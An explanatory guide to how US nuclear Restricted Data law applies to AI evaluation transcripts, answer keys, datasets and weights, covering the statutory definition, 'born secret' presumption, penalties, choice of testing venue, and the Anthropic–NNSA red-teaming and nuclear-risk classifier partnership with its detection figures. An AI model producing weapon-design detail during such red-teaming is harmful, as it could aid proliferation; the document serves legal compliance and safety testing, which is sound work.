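# Handling AI evaluation transcripts, datasets and model weights that may contain nuclear Restricted Data

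## What Restricted Data is and which records an AI evaluation creates

Restricted Data (RD) is a category of secret information in United States law. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Congress created the category in 1946, and the Department of Energy administers it. AI developers now test whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and a model may write RD during such a test.

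Suppose a tester at an AI company, who holds no security clearance, asks a model about weapon design and gets back two pages of specific, confidently worded text. One claim, fact A, seems to matter more than the rest. Nobody in the room can tell whether fact A is correct or whether it is secret. The text carries no classification marking because the model has only just written it. The lack of any official decision about new text would matter a great deal for most kinds of government secret, but it matters much less for RD because of how the law defines RD.

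### The statutory definition

The definition stands in section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. NIST's *restricted data* entry, in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduces it in three parts. RD means "all data" concerning any of these subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material;
3. the use of such material in the production of energy.

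The only exclusion is for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act. The *Restricted Data* entry in the Department of Energy's glossary begins with "all information" where the statute has "all data", so the department does not read "data" as meaning only numbers or measurements.

The Act's definition of "design" includes plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research and development data behind that information, according to the copy at CustomsMobile. Both a blueprint and a half-finished calculation in a model's output can therefore count as design. A related statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 47f*, defines an "atomic weapon" as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes the means of transporting or propelling the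 device if it is separable. The same statute defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235, and any other material that the government adds under the Act.

The exclusion removes the large amount of information that the government has since declassified. Without the exclusion, a literal reading of the third part would make most of civil nuclear power secret.

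Senator McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the technical information related to it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the doctrine, recounts that the line between the two proved hard to draw and that the final Act controlled both. The government then owned essentially all of the country's fissionable material and controlled the research, so the new rule applied mostly to its own laboratories and contractors. The 1954 Act opened the field to private industry and added weapon "design" to the definition of Restricted Data. It also made declassification easier by requiring officials to find only that publication would pose no "undue risk", rather than that it would not adversely affect the common defense and security.

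### Born secret

Information that fits the definition is RD from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it or decided to classify it. The usual phrase for this is "born secret". *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* uses "born classified" and contrasts RD with National Security Information (NSI), which is classified under a presidential executive order. A new idea about nuclear weapon design is RD immediately, but a new idea about radar is not NSI until an official with the right authority decides that it is.

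The phrase overstates the rule. According to a footnote in the same history, the Department of Energy still determines whether a given piece of information falls within the definition. The history also describes an exception for research on new methods of separating isotopes. Under rules dating from 1967 and 1972, this research could stay unclassified until a method showed a reasonable potential for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material, a stage the history calls "adolescence".

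The current regulation is part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. Under it, new information that fits the definition is presumptively RD until the Director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The subject alone is not enough at that point. The Director must also find that unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security, and weighs, among other things, how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group towards a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the Director cannot classify. (For information that a private party generates outside a government contract,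 the decision belongs to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy.)

So "born secret" works today as a presumption that applies immediately and that an official may lift later. This is milder than the phrase suggests, but it is little help to a tester who has a page of text about weapon design and no official determination of whether it is Restricted Data.

A model that learned only from public text can still write RD. Under the regulation, the open literature may contain information that remains RD, and an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify anything. Wide publication counts in favour of leaving information unclassified, but it is one factor for the Director to weigh, and a tester cannot settle the question by finding fact A on a website.

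The other is to phone someone who holds a clearance. People with access to RD are under a "no comment" rule, which forbids them to confirm or expand upon the classification status or technical accuracy of suspected RD in the open literature, because a comment from someone who knows can do more damage than the publication did. A private test log is not open literature, so the rule may not literally cover the call. The reasoning behind it still applies, because a weapons scientist who confirmed fact A over the phone would give the tester the one thing the tester lacked.

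The possibility that fact A is wrong gives the tester no grounds for treating the text as harmless. Neither the statutory definition nor the regulation's test for new information mentions accuracy. A false claim would presumably be less likely to meet the "undue risk" standard, but only someone with access to the correct answer can tell that it is false.

### Categories and levels

Every classified item has a category, which reflects its legal basis and subject, and a level, which reflects how much harm its disclosure would do.

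| Category | Legal basis | How information comes to be in it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data (RD) | Atomic Energy Act | By subject, from its origin |
| Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(d) | The Energy and Defense Departments jointly move it out of RD because it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons |
| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(e) | The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence jointly move it out of RD because intelligence work requires it |
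| National Security Information (NSI) | Executive Order 13526 | An authorized official decides |

Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, though its name has misled people for decades. It was moved to a different category so that the armed forces could protect it in much the same way as NSI. TFNI concerns the nuclear programs of other nations and of groups within them. It excludes information about British or Canadian programs that is RD or FRD, and American RD that the United States has sent abroad. It also excludes an analyst's evaluation of a foreign program if the evaluation draws on American RD, unless officials have specifically moved it too. The U.S. Code allows the two agencies to restore foreign information to RD when the need for removing it has diminished.

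Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) and Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) both start as Restricted Data (RD). A tester looking at new text about weapons therefore has no reason to sort it among the three categories, and no authority to do so.

RD, FRD and TFNI are classified at three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Confidential applies to undue risk to the common defense and security, Secret to serious damage to national security, and Top Secret to exceptionally grave damage to national security. NSI uses the same three names, so an item can be Secret RD or Secret NSI, but the two are not interchangeable. For example, NSI may lose its protection automatically on a set date or event, while matter containing RD never does.

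Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is a statutory category for sensitive but unclassified material about certain nuclear facilities, their security, and weapons topics that the government has declassified. Even if a reviewer finds no RD in a text, the text may still fall into this category, in which case its holder cannot publish it freely.

### Information and matter

The regulation distinguishes information from the matter that carries it. "Information" is "facts, data, or knowledge" in any medium. "Matter" is "any combination of physical documents, electronic instances of information or data", including email, whether at rest or in transit, and any other presentation or representation of data, regardless of physical form. "Classified matter" is "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information".

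Suppose that fact A is RD and appears in a transcript, a backup of that transcript and a meeting slide. That one piece of information is then contained in three items of classified matter. Deleting the slide removes one item, but fact A is still RD. The words "in transit" are also relevant because a model's answer usually crosses a network before anybody reads it.

In the third definition, evaluation teams are most likely to overlook the word "reveals". A record can reveal a fact without stating it. For example, a note that reads "the second answer is right, the first is not" contains no weapon data, but it may reveal some to someone who has both answers.

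These three definitions come from the regulation, not the Act, so the Department of Energy can change them. A copy of the eCFR current to 6 August 2026 has the same wording. The department's May 2026 proposed rule, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), would make part 1045 expire five years after a final rule takes effect unless the department extends it. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew a parallel direct final rule on 9 July after adverse comments, and that the proposed rule was still pending then. If the regulation expired, section 11(y) of the Act would remain in force.

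### What the regulation presumes

Part 1045 also lists six broad areas that officials presume to be RD and fourteen that they presume to be unclassified. The eCFR text qualifies these lists with "generally", so a new piece of information in a listed area may turn out to be RD or unclassified.

| Subject | Presumed RD | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons | The fact that weapons use safety features |
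| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are useful mainly for weapon design and analysis | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
| Making nuclear material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation |
| Reactors | Features of military reactors, above all naval ones, that civilian power reactors do not share or need | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except uranium enrichment technologies |
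| Performance | Specific deployments, yields and capabilities | Generic weapon effects; the fact, time, place and yield range of U.S. tests |

Information about the vulnerabilities of American weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use is also presumptively RD. Information about basic science (including mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering), magnetic confinement fusion, and uranium and thorium ores is presumptively not RD, nor is information that relates solely to health, safety or the environment.

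The pairs help with easy cases. A model's explanation of what fission is, or its general description of how a plant makes nuclear material, is unclassified. But the boundary often runs between "general" and "detailed", and a good answer to a hard question tends to move from general to detailed within a paragraph. The tester's two pages may well begin with unclassified physics and end with Restricted Data.

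Officials make the more detailed distinctions in classification guides, approved lists of topics that state what is secret, at which level and in which category. The tester cannot consult these guides, because agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know.

### The records that one evaluation leaves

An evaluation produces more than the answer on the screen. Each of the following is a separate record that could contain fact A in a different way.

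- Prompts: an expert who writes a question can give away fact A through what the question assumes or how narrowly it aims.
- The answer key, meaning the reference answers or scoring rubric: if fact A is the right answer, the key states it outright and vouches for it.
- Transcripts, which hold the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and any recorded reasoning: the model may reach fact A in its working and then leave it out of the final answer.
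- Grades: a mark of "correct" beside an answer confirms fact A to anyone who can see both.
- Grader-model logs, from a second AI model that scores the first one's answers: the grader commonly receives the answer and the key together, and may explain in fresh words why they match.
- Fine-tuning data, the examples that developers use to train a model further: a team that reuses expert answers or old transcripts copies fact A into a new dataset.
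- Model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds: a model may be able to reproduce fact A on request, though whether its weights then "contain" RD is an unsettled question.

Of these records, an answer key written by someone with weapons experience is much more likely to contain Restricted Data than a set of prompts that uncleared staff drew from a textbook. Losing the answer key is also worse, because an expert has vouched for the answers. The contents of transcripts are the hardest to predict, since nobody chose them in advance.

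Unclassified facts can also make a classified statement when combined in a specific way, which the regulation calls classification by "association". Most evaluation software does this combining automatically, because it stores each prompt with its answer and grade in one file. In the tester's case, an automated pipeline would have written fact A to the transcript, sent it to the grader and entered a score in the results file before she reached the second page.

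## Working out which nuclear secrecy rules bind a test

The tester with fact A on her screen would be in a better position if her company had worked out which rules applied before testing began. The same two pages of text can fall under quite different rules depending on who commissioned the test, who took part in it and where the questions came from. A company can work this out beforehand by answering four questions.

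### Questions to settle before the first prompt

The rules that bind a test depend partly on whether the work is done under a government contract or agreement. The eCFR text of part 1045 defines a "contractor" as any commercial, educational or other entity at any tier, including one that has signed an agreement with the federal government to perform under a "contract, license, or other agreement". The definition does not mention payment, so an unpaid testing arrangement with a national laboratory may make an AI company a contractor. A subcontract from a firm that works for an agency may also do so. Agencies must write the requirements of part 1045 into any contract that gives access to RD or generates matter containing it. The company's lawyers should look for that clause and, if the test concerns nuclear weapons and the clause is missing, ask why. They should also ask who will receive the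 results, because information "produced by or for" the government counts as government information.

The rules that bind a test depend partly on whether anyone involved has, or once had, access to RD. People with access must take training and must submit matter that potentially contains RD for review. Access normally requires both a personnel clearance and a facility clearance. A personnel clearance follows an investigation of the individual, which for a "Q" clearance is a background investigation. A Q clearance authorizes access to Secret RD, according to the Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997). A facility clearance covers the organization and the site where it will keep the material. Neither clearance substitutes for the other, so a consultant's Q clearance does not make the company's laptop a lawful place to store RD, and it does not allow his colleagues to read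 the RD he has access to.

A private company with no government contract can apply for an access permit under part 725 of the same title, and part 1016 then governs how it safeguards what it receives. These permits are for civilian uses of atomic energy. The subject categories in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) include reactor physics and chemical separations, and a permit for either would not cover a test about weapon design. In its 2018 preamble to the current eCFR text, the department called the number of private entities with access to RD "very small" and gave permit holders and firms working on isotope separation as examples.

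If any input comes from a classified source, most of the uncertainty disappears, because the information is already RD and rewording it doesn't change that. Under the regulation, new matter that paraphrases or restates a source document takes on that document's classification. A question that a former weapons scientist writes from memory can also contain RD, even though there is no source document. The company should therefore record where every question, reference answer and training document came from.

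Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2164) is relevant if foreign staff or foreign evaluators will see the questions or the output. It allows the United States to share RD with other nations under agreements for cooperation, each limited to particular subjects. It permits exchanges on weapon design only with a nation that has already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. These agreements are between governments. They do not entitle a partner country's citizen working as an engineer in California to open a transcript, or that country's AI testing institute to receive one by email. Under the standard notice on a Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) document, which cites section 144, holders must also handle FRD as RD in foreign dissemination.

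The last question applies even to companies that consider themselves wholly domestic, because if every engineer in the firm can search a log, so can its foreign engineers, wherever they work.

### Two readings of a private laboratory's position

Part 1045 can be read in two ways even if the answer to all four questions is no, meaning that the company has no government agreement, nobody involved has ever held a clearance, the inputs are public, and only Americans can see the results.

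On the broad reading, the regulation binds the company. Section 1045.10 covers any person who generates matter that potentially contains RD, and the definition of "person" includes corporations. Under section 1045.30, new information within the statutory definition is presumed to be RD until the department's Director of Classification makes an initial determination, so the tester's two pages would be presumed secret as soon as the model wrote them. She would have to protect them as a working paper, at the highest level and category they might contain, and have them reviewed by an RD Derivative Classifier, someone trained and authorized to decide whether an item contains RD. Anyone who "generates or possesses" such matter must also have the department review it before releasing it to the public.

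On the narrow reading, the text is not classified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides that it is. Under sections 1045.45(a) and 1045.90, only these two officials may classify privately generated information as RD. They must decide in writing and may not delegate the decision, and the department must then notify the public through the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. An earlier version of the rule, *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, required the official to decide "personally". These requirements would be odd if every private text on the subject were already classified without such a decision.

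Two provisions support the narrow reading. "Classified information" means information "determined to be" RD under the Act and the regulation, and nobody has made that determination about the tester's pages. The presumption in section 1045.30 lasts until the Director decides, yet the Director has no power to decide about private information, so the section's drafters probably had government work in mind. The department's 2018 preamble offers weaker support. It described the rule as applying to agencies and private entities "who have access to RD", but the department wrote this while certifying that the rule would cost small organizations little, and section 1045.10 lists people who generate potential RD separately from people who have access to it.

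The history of the regulation favours the broad reading. When the Department of Energy proposed the first version in 1997, it traced its authority over private information to the Act's definition of RD, and the rule only limited who could use that authority. The department also said its procedures would de-emphasize the "born classified" idea but not abolish it, because that would require amending the Act. Before the 2018 revision, an "authorized holder" had to submit matter for review if they believed it might be RD. The eCFR version no longer refers to the holder or to their belief, and the department explained that a holder's belief might be unreliable.

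An uncleared company cannot easily comply with the rules under the broad reading. It has no derivative classifiers on staff, because they get their authority through agencies, and it has no approved system for storing a working paper. The sanctions in part 1045 also fit such a company poorly. Misclassifying information can bring civil or criminal penalties, but other violations can bring only administrative sanctions, such as reprimand or suspension, which mean little to someone who neither works for the government nor holds a clearance.

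It matters a great deal whether fact A is new. If government scientists worked it out decades ago and a classification guide lists it, then it is already RD, and the model has produced another copy of it. The Secretary seems to have no need to classify the same fact again because a private company arrived at it independently. The special procedure makes much more sense for an invention that the government has never considered. In 1997 the department called the nuclear field "quite mature" and expected most new information to add detail in areas its guides already covered. If that is still true, a correct and specific answer about weapon design is more likely to repeat an existing secret than to create one. The narrow reading would then protect the company least in the cases that matter most, and the tester cannot tell whether a given answer repeats an existing secret.

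Secrecy rules can still apply to a test on an unclassified subject. The Director may classify new information in a field that the department has declassified, unless that information is already widely disseminated in the open literature. The 1997 proposal gave the example of a major breakthrough in reprocessing reactor fuel, a field whose established techniques are unclassified.

A company can handle suspect text as the broad reading requires, as far as it is able, without first resolving the dispute. It can leave any argument for the narrow reading to its lawyers. Too much caution causes some delay and loss of data, but a disclosure cannot be undone. The company can also ask the department. Anyone may write to the Director of Classification about the policies in part 1045, and the Director aims to answer within 60 days. The letter should describe the planned test and ask which procedure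 applies, without quoting any suspect output.

### When the government has classified private work

The Secretary has used the power over private information at least once. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* announced that the Secretary had classified as RD "certain elements" of a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing the method since 1992, and the American firm USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further in 1996. The notice did not identify the classified elements, and the rule does not require a notice to reveal any details.

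*DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News, called this the first such notice under the rule. A department official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision. The newsletter also explained that the power is unusual because the government can classify information by executive order only if it owns, produced or controls it, while the Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. In theory, the government could claim a napkin on which a private citizen had sketched a nuclear weapon.

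Secrecy News later described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then corrected itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Office of Classification, recalled at least one other, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director, remembered that in the early 1970s the government had treated some laser fusion technology belonging to a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, told "any person" working on isotope separation to report once a process had been demonstrated. He said officials had a long history of approaching people in the private sector whose work needed review.

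These precedents are only partly useful to an AI company. They concern technologies that a firm had developed deliberately over years, with engineers who understood them and a commercial reason to cooperate with the government. A model can produce a page about weapon design in seconds for a tester who does not understand it. The Secretary could not practically make a formal decision on each such page, so the department may rely on the broad reading or write a new rule. In the earlier cases, officials did make contact early and agree on terms, and a company planning a series of nuclear evaluations could reasonably try to arrange the same.

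### United States v. Progressive

The best-known attempt to enforce the Act against private citizens involved an article written for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wrote it in the late 1970s using public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy was shielding the weapons program from public debate.

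The department saw the article before publication. Officials told the editors that it contained RD and offered to help them rewrite it, but the editors refused. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

The government's case was difficult because Morland had used open sources. *AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton analysis of the Act and AI by Zhang and Henderson, recounts that the government accepted that much of the information was public. It argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this argument, Morland's contribution was to select and connect facts that other people had left apart. The regulation now calls a similar idea classification by association.

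Judge Robert Warren reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a trial. He recognized that he was restraining the press before publication, which American courts almost never permit, but he thought a mistaken ruling against the magazine could be corrected later, while one against the government might not be. He also held that "communicate" in the Act covers printing RD in a magazine.

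The case never went to trial. The magazine appealed, and in September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter that contained similar information. The government then dropped its case because an injunction could no longer keep the information secret. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

A language model trains on an enormous quantity of public text and can likewise combine facts that no single author put together. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a developer whose model outputs such a synthesis has a "high chance" of being held liable, but United States v. Progressive does not support so strong a conclusion. The decision was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, which does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed it. It stopped the publication of an article but punished nobody. The editors meant to publish the article worldwide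 after officials had warned them about it. The judge did not have to consider a company that finds similar text in a private log and wants to keep it private.

The case also did not test the government's power over new private ideas. Secrecy News distinguishes it from SILEX because Morland's article concerned information that the government had already generated and classified. The case is therefore a precedent for when fact A is an old secret that the model has rediscovered. The ruling favours the government there, since using public sources and having no clearance did not help Morland in the trial court. The case ended without settling whether the Constitution allows such control of private speech, and Secrecy News noted in 2001 that the courts had still not tested the question.

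### Criminal penalties and injunctions

Each offence in sections 2274 to 2277 of title 42 requires an act and a state of mind, so possessing RD by accident is not itself one of them.

| Section | Act | State of mind | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating RD to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
| 2274(b) | Communicating RD to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either of those ends | Ten years |
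| 2275 | Acquiring RD | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life imprisonment |
| 2276 | Removing, altering or destroying RD used in certain government-backed nuclear work | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life imprisonment |
| 2277 | Disclosing RD to someone not authorized to receive it | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data is RD and that the recipient is not authorized | A fine |

Section 2274 applies to anyone who has RD, "lawfully or unlawfully", so a company cannot avoid it by arguing that it never had permission to hold the data. Prosecutors would still have to prove the required state of mind. A tester who shows two alarming pages to her manager, so that the company can contain them, has no purpose of harming the country and little reason to expect harm. That changes if the company publishes the transcript, or sends it to a foreign evaluator, after one of its own staff has warned that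 it may contain weapon design information. Under the section, an advantage to any foreign nation is enough, even a friendly one.

Section 2277, by contrast, doesn't require intent to harm or an expectation of harm. Its main offence covers only current and former employees of government agencies, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees, and employees of contractors and licensees. A retired weapons designer is therefore covered for life, so evaluation teams that hire experts should read the section closely. An AI engineer who has never worked for the government or one of its contractors is covered only if she conspires with someone to pass on or receive RD.

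In Zhang and Henderson's reading, Judge Warren treated the required "reason to believe" as established once he accepted that the information could injure the country, without looking for separate evidence of what the editors believed. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might come to pose nuclear risks, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use those warnings to show what a company had reason to believe. This argument is plausible for an injunction but weaker for a prosecution, because a jury must find the state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and a general warning about future models is quite different from a belief about one particular page. A company that stopped issuing warnings for this reason would gain little, because its own test results would be better evidence of what it knew.

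Section 2280 allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or a regulation under it, or who "is about to" do so, even if no crime has been committed. A company acting in good faith is more likely to face an injunction than prosecution. The government could ask a judge to forbid publication of a paper, a dataset or a model. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

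Under part 824 of the energy regulations, contractors can also face civil penalties for security violations. In May 2026, the Department of Energy published a direct final rule under which that part would have expired in July 2027, and the permit rules in parts 725 and 1016 in July 2031, unless extended. The department withdrew the rule before it took effect, Foley & Lardner reported. The criminal and injunction provisions are in the Act, so changing the regulations cannot remove them.

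### Three tests worked through

#### Example – A private test with no cleared staff

An AI company writes 40 questions based on university textbooks and tests its newest model on them. It has no government agreement that relates to the work, and nobody on the team has held a security clearance. The team has recorded the source of each question.

The company needs no permit or clearance to ask its questions. Part 1045 may or may not bind it, for the reasons above, but the Act binds it either way if it communicates RD. Before it starts, it should limit access to the results to a short list of named people and find out whether any of them are foreign nationals. It should also require review before anyone publishes transcripts or sends them to outside graders, and decide who will contact the department if an answer looks too specific.

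If the model produces fact A, the company's best argument is that the text is privately generated and that the Secretary has made no determination about it. That argument is weaker if fact A matches an existing secret, so the company should not treat the argument as permission to circulate the text.

#### Example – The same test with a cleared consultant

The company doubts it can judge the answers itself, so it hires a consultant who designed weapons at a national laboratory and still holds a Q clearance for other work. He will improve the questions and grade the answers from home.

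The prompts may be almost identical, but the legal position is very different. The consultant has access to RD, so part 1045 applies to him on either reading. He must submit anything that potentially contains RD for review, even if the company would have kept it. What he knows came from government work, and the company cannot call it privately generated once he has typed it into a rubric. If he tells the team that fact A is correct, he may disclose RD to people who are not authorized to receive it, and section 2277 would not require any intent to harm. (The regulation's "no comment" rule points the same way.)

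His clearance does not solve this, because it is for other work and the company has no facility clearance. He should speak to the classification office of the agency that sponsors him before he sees any of the questions. If the company needs his judgement on weapon design, it should move that part of the test into a government arrangement. If it only needs help with general physics, it would be better to hire a physicist who has never had access.

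Suppose instead that he retired ten years ago and his clearance has lapsed. He no longer has authorized access, but he still remembers what he learned, and section 2277 covers former employees. The company should ask candidates about past access as well as present clearances.

#### Example – A test under a national-laboratory agreement

The company signs an agreement with a national laboratory. The laboratory's scientists will write the questions and grade the answers, and the company will supply the model and two engineers.

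More rules apply here than in the other examples, and their requirements are clearer. The company is probably a contractor under part 1045, and the results are at least partly information produced for the government, so the Secretary's special procedure for private information should not apply. The laboratory has derivative classifiers who can review transcripts against the guides, and the Director can decide about anything new. The two engineers will need personnel clearances if they are to see RD, and the company will need a facility clearance if any RD is to be moved from the laboratory to its premises. A foreign engineer cannot join them unless an agreement under section 144 covers both the subject and the exchange.

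Section 1045.45(a) reserves for the Secretary private information that is "not under a Government contract", but the definition of a contractor extends to any "other agreement". It could therefore be unclear which provision covers a company that signs a memorandum of understanding rather than a contract. The memorandum should state who owns the prompts, outputs and scores, and which classification procedure applies to them.

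The company should also decide which results it will receive. An overall result may be unclassified, but a list showing which answers were right may not be, and the laboratory has to decide whether the results are classified before it sends anything. If the two engineers then return to the company's evaluation team, they take what they have learned with them. Any later test they help design will have people with RD access working on it, even if the company pays for all of it and uses only public textbooks.

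## Choosing where to run a nuclear evaluation

Once a company knows which rules apply to its test, it must decide where the model will run and who will read its output. It has three workable options. It can test the model on its own unclassified systems, using proxy questions that stay away from weapons. It can give the model to the government to test inside a classified system. Or the two can split the work, with government experts testing the model in a classified setting and then giving the company unclassified guidance that its engineers can use.

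| | Unclassified test with proxies | Test inside a classified system | Split test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the outputs | Company staff, and anyone else who can search the logs | Cleared people with a need to know, mostly in government | Government testers see the secret outputs; the company sees only those of its own later tests |
| What the developer learns | Every answer and score | What the government releases, perhaps only an overall finding | Unclassified guidance for building safeguards |
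| Where a spill could occur | On company systems, as soon as the model writes the text | Wherever material leaves the system, or inside it if it lacks authorization for RD | In the guidance, or on company systems during later tests |
| What the test can establish | Whether the model has relevant background knowledge | Whether its answers are correct and would help a weapons builder | Whether a safeguard agrees with the government's judgement |

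### Proxy questions on an unclassified system

A proxy question tests knowledge or skill that weapons work would also need, but on a subject where the answer is public, such as university-level reactor physics. A developer can start such a test immediately, without security clearances. Its testers can read every answer, rerun the questions on the next model and see exactly what changed. Neither of the other arrangements gives a developer that much detail.

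A low score on a proxy test, such as an undergraduate nuclear engineering exam, is more informative than a high one. A model that fails is unlikely to help much with anything harder, unless it failed because its safety training made it refuse. A high score shows that the model has a good student's knowledge, but most good students could not build a weapon. Judging weapons capability from the score requires knowing how closely the tested skills match those needed to build a weapon. The people best placed to judge that match have access to Restricted Data and cannot explain their reasoning to the company.

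Unclassified questions do not guarantee unclassified answers, because a model may offer detail that nobody requested. The risk grows when the company removes the model's safeguards in order to measure what it can do and not merely what it will agree to do. The company would then be running its least restrained model on the system with the fewest protections for RD. It can lower the risk by asking for a number, or a choice between fixed options, instead of an essay. (A large collection of unclassified questions can also become classified by compilation.)

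### Testing inside a classified system

Cleared experts on a suitable classified system can ask the model about weapons directly and compare its answers with what the government knows. They can establish whether an answer is correct, whether it is secret and whether it would save a weapons builder any time.

The trade-off is that the company learns only what the government decides to release, unless some of its own staff have the clearances and a need to know. A finding of "no serious concern" may be enough to decide whether to launch the model. A finding of "serious concern" without detail is much less useful, because the engineers would know there was a problem but not what to fix. Outside researchers cannot check either finding.

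A reassuring test result also may not apply to the public version of the model. The government needs a copy of the model on its own system, and the developer may release a successor before the testers have finished. The copy probably won't have every tool that customers can use, such as live web search.

Spills can still happen on a classified system. If a model writes RD on a system authorized only for Top Secret NSI, that is a spill, even if everyone in the room has a clearance. Material can also leave the system during routine work. For example, an engineer might copy an error message into a support request without noticing that it contains part of an answer. Any output therefore needs classification review before it leaves the system.

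### The split used by Anthropic and the NNSA

The best-documented case is a partnership between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. It began in April 2024 as a classified test and became a split arrangement about a year later.

In the first stage, NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude, meaning they tried to make it produce dangerous material. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that they had started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and that the pilot would run until February 2025 so they could test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon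 Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

So the public knows that the test took place but almost nothing about its result. The test led to a new safeguard, but this is weak evidence that the testers found something worrying, since an agency might want a safeguard in place before a model becomes dangerous.

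Anthropic described the second stage in August 2025. NNSA staff drew on their red-teaming to give the company a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The company says NNSA wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared", a phrase that does not name the level. The list was presumably unclassified, since Anthropic's staff used it to build a filter for ordinary customer traffic. It may still be controlled, in which case the company could not pass it on freely.

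The list shows the main difficulty with a split. Vague indicators are safe to hand over but may catch little. Adding detail makes them a better filter but also reveals more about what worries the government and why. Only NNSA can see both the secret outputs and the draft list, so only NNSA can judge that tradeoff, and Anthropic has to take the list on trust.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter labels email. (It is unrelated to the RD Derivative Classifier, who is a person.) The two sides then had to check the AI classifier without showing each other their data, because NNSA could not release classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 synthetic ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a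 new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

The company received no RD through this exchange as long as the examples, the indicators and NNSA's feedback were all unclassified. Any of the three could have revealed RD, and feedback is perhaps the easiest to overlook. If NNSA says one prompt is more worrying than another, that can reveal something even when both prompts are harmless.

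### What the classifier's figures show

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of the concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but later corrected the error.

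The published percentages also show roughly how many of the test prompts were concerning. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so an overall error rate of 3.8% and a miss rate of 5.2% imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If the set held a little over 300 prompts, roughly 230 were concerning and only about 85 were benign, and the classifier missed about 12 of the concerning ones.

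Eighty-five benign conversations are a small sample to support a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of benign conversations would still make no errors on 85 of them nearly one time in five. That 2% would matter a great deal in real use because concerning conversations are rare. If customers held 100,000 benign conversations on nuclear topics and 100 concerning ones, the classifier would catch about 95 of the concerning ones and wrongly flag 2,000 benign ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

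The classifier raised false alarms when it ran on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another tool then summarized several flagged conversations together, and this step identified them as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that its own red-teamers sent during routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. Anthropic concluded that the system works well on real traffic, but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

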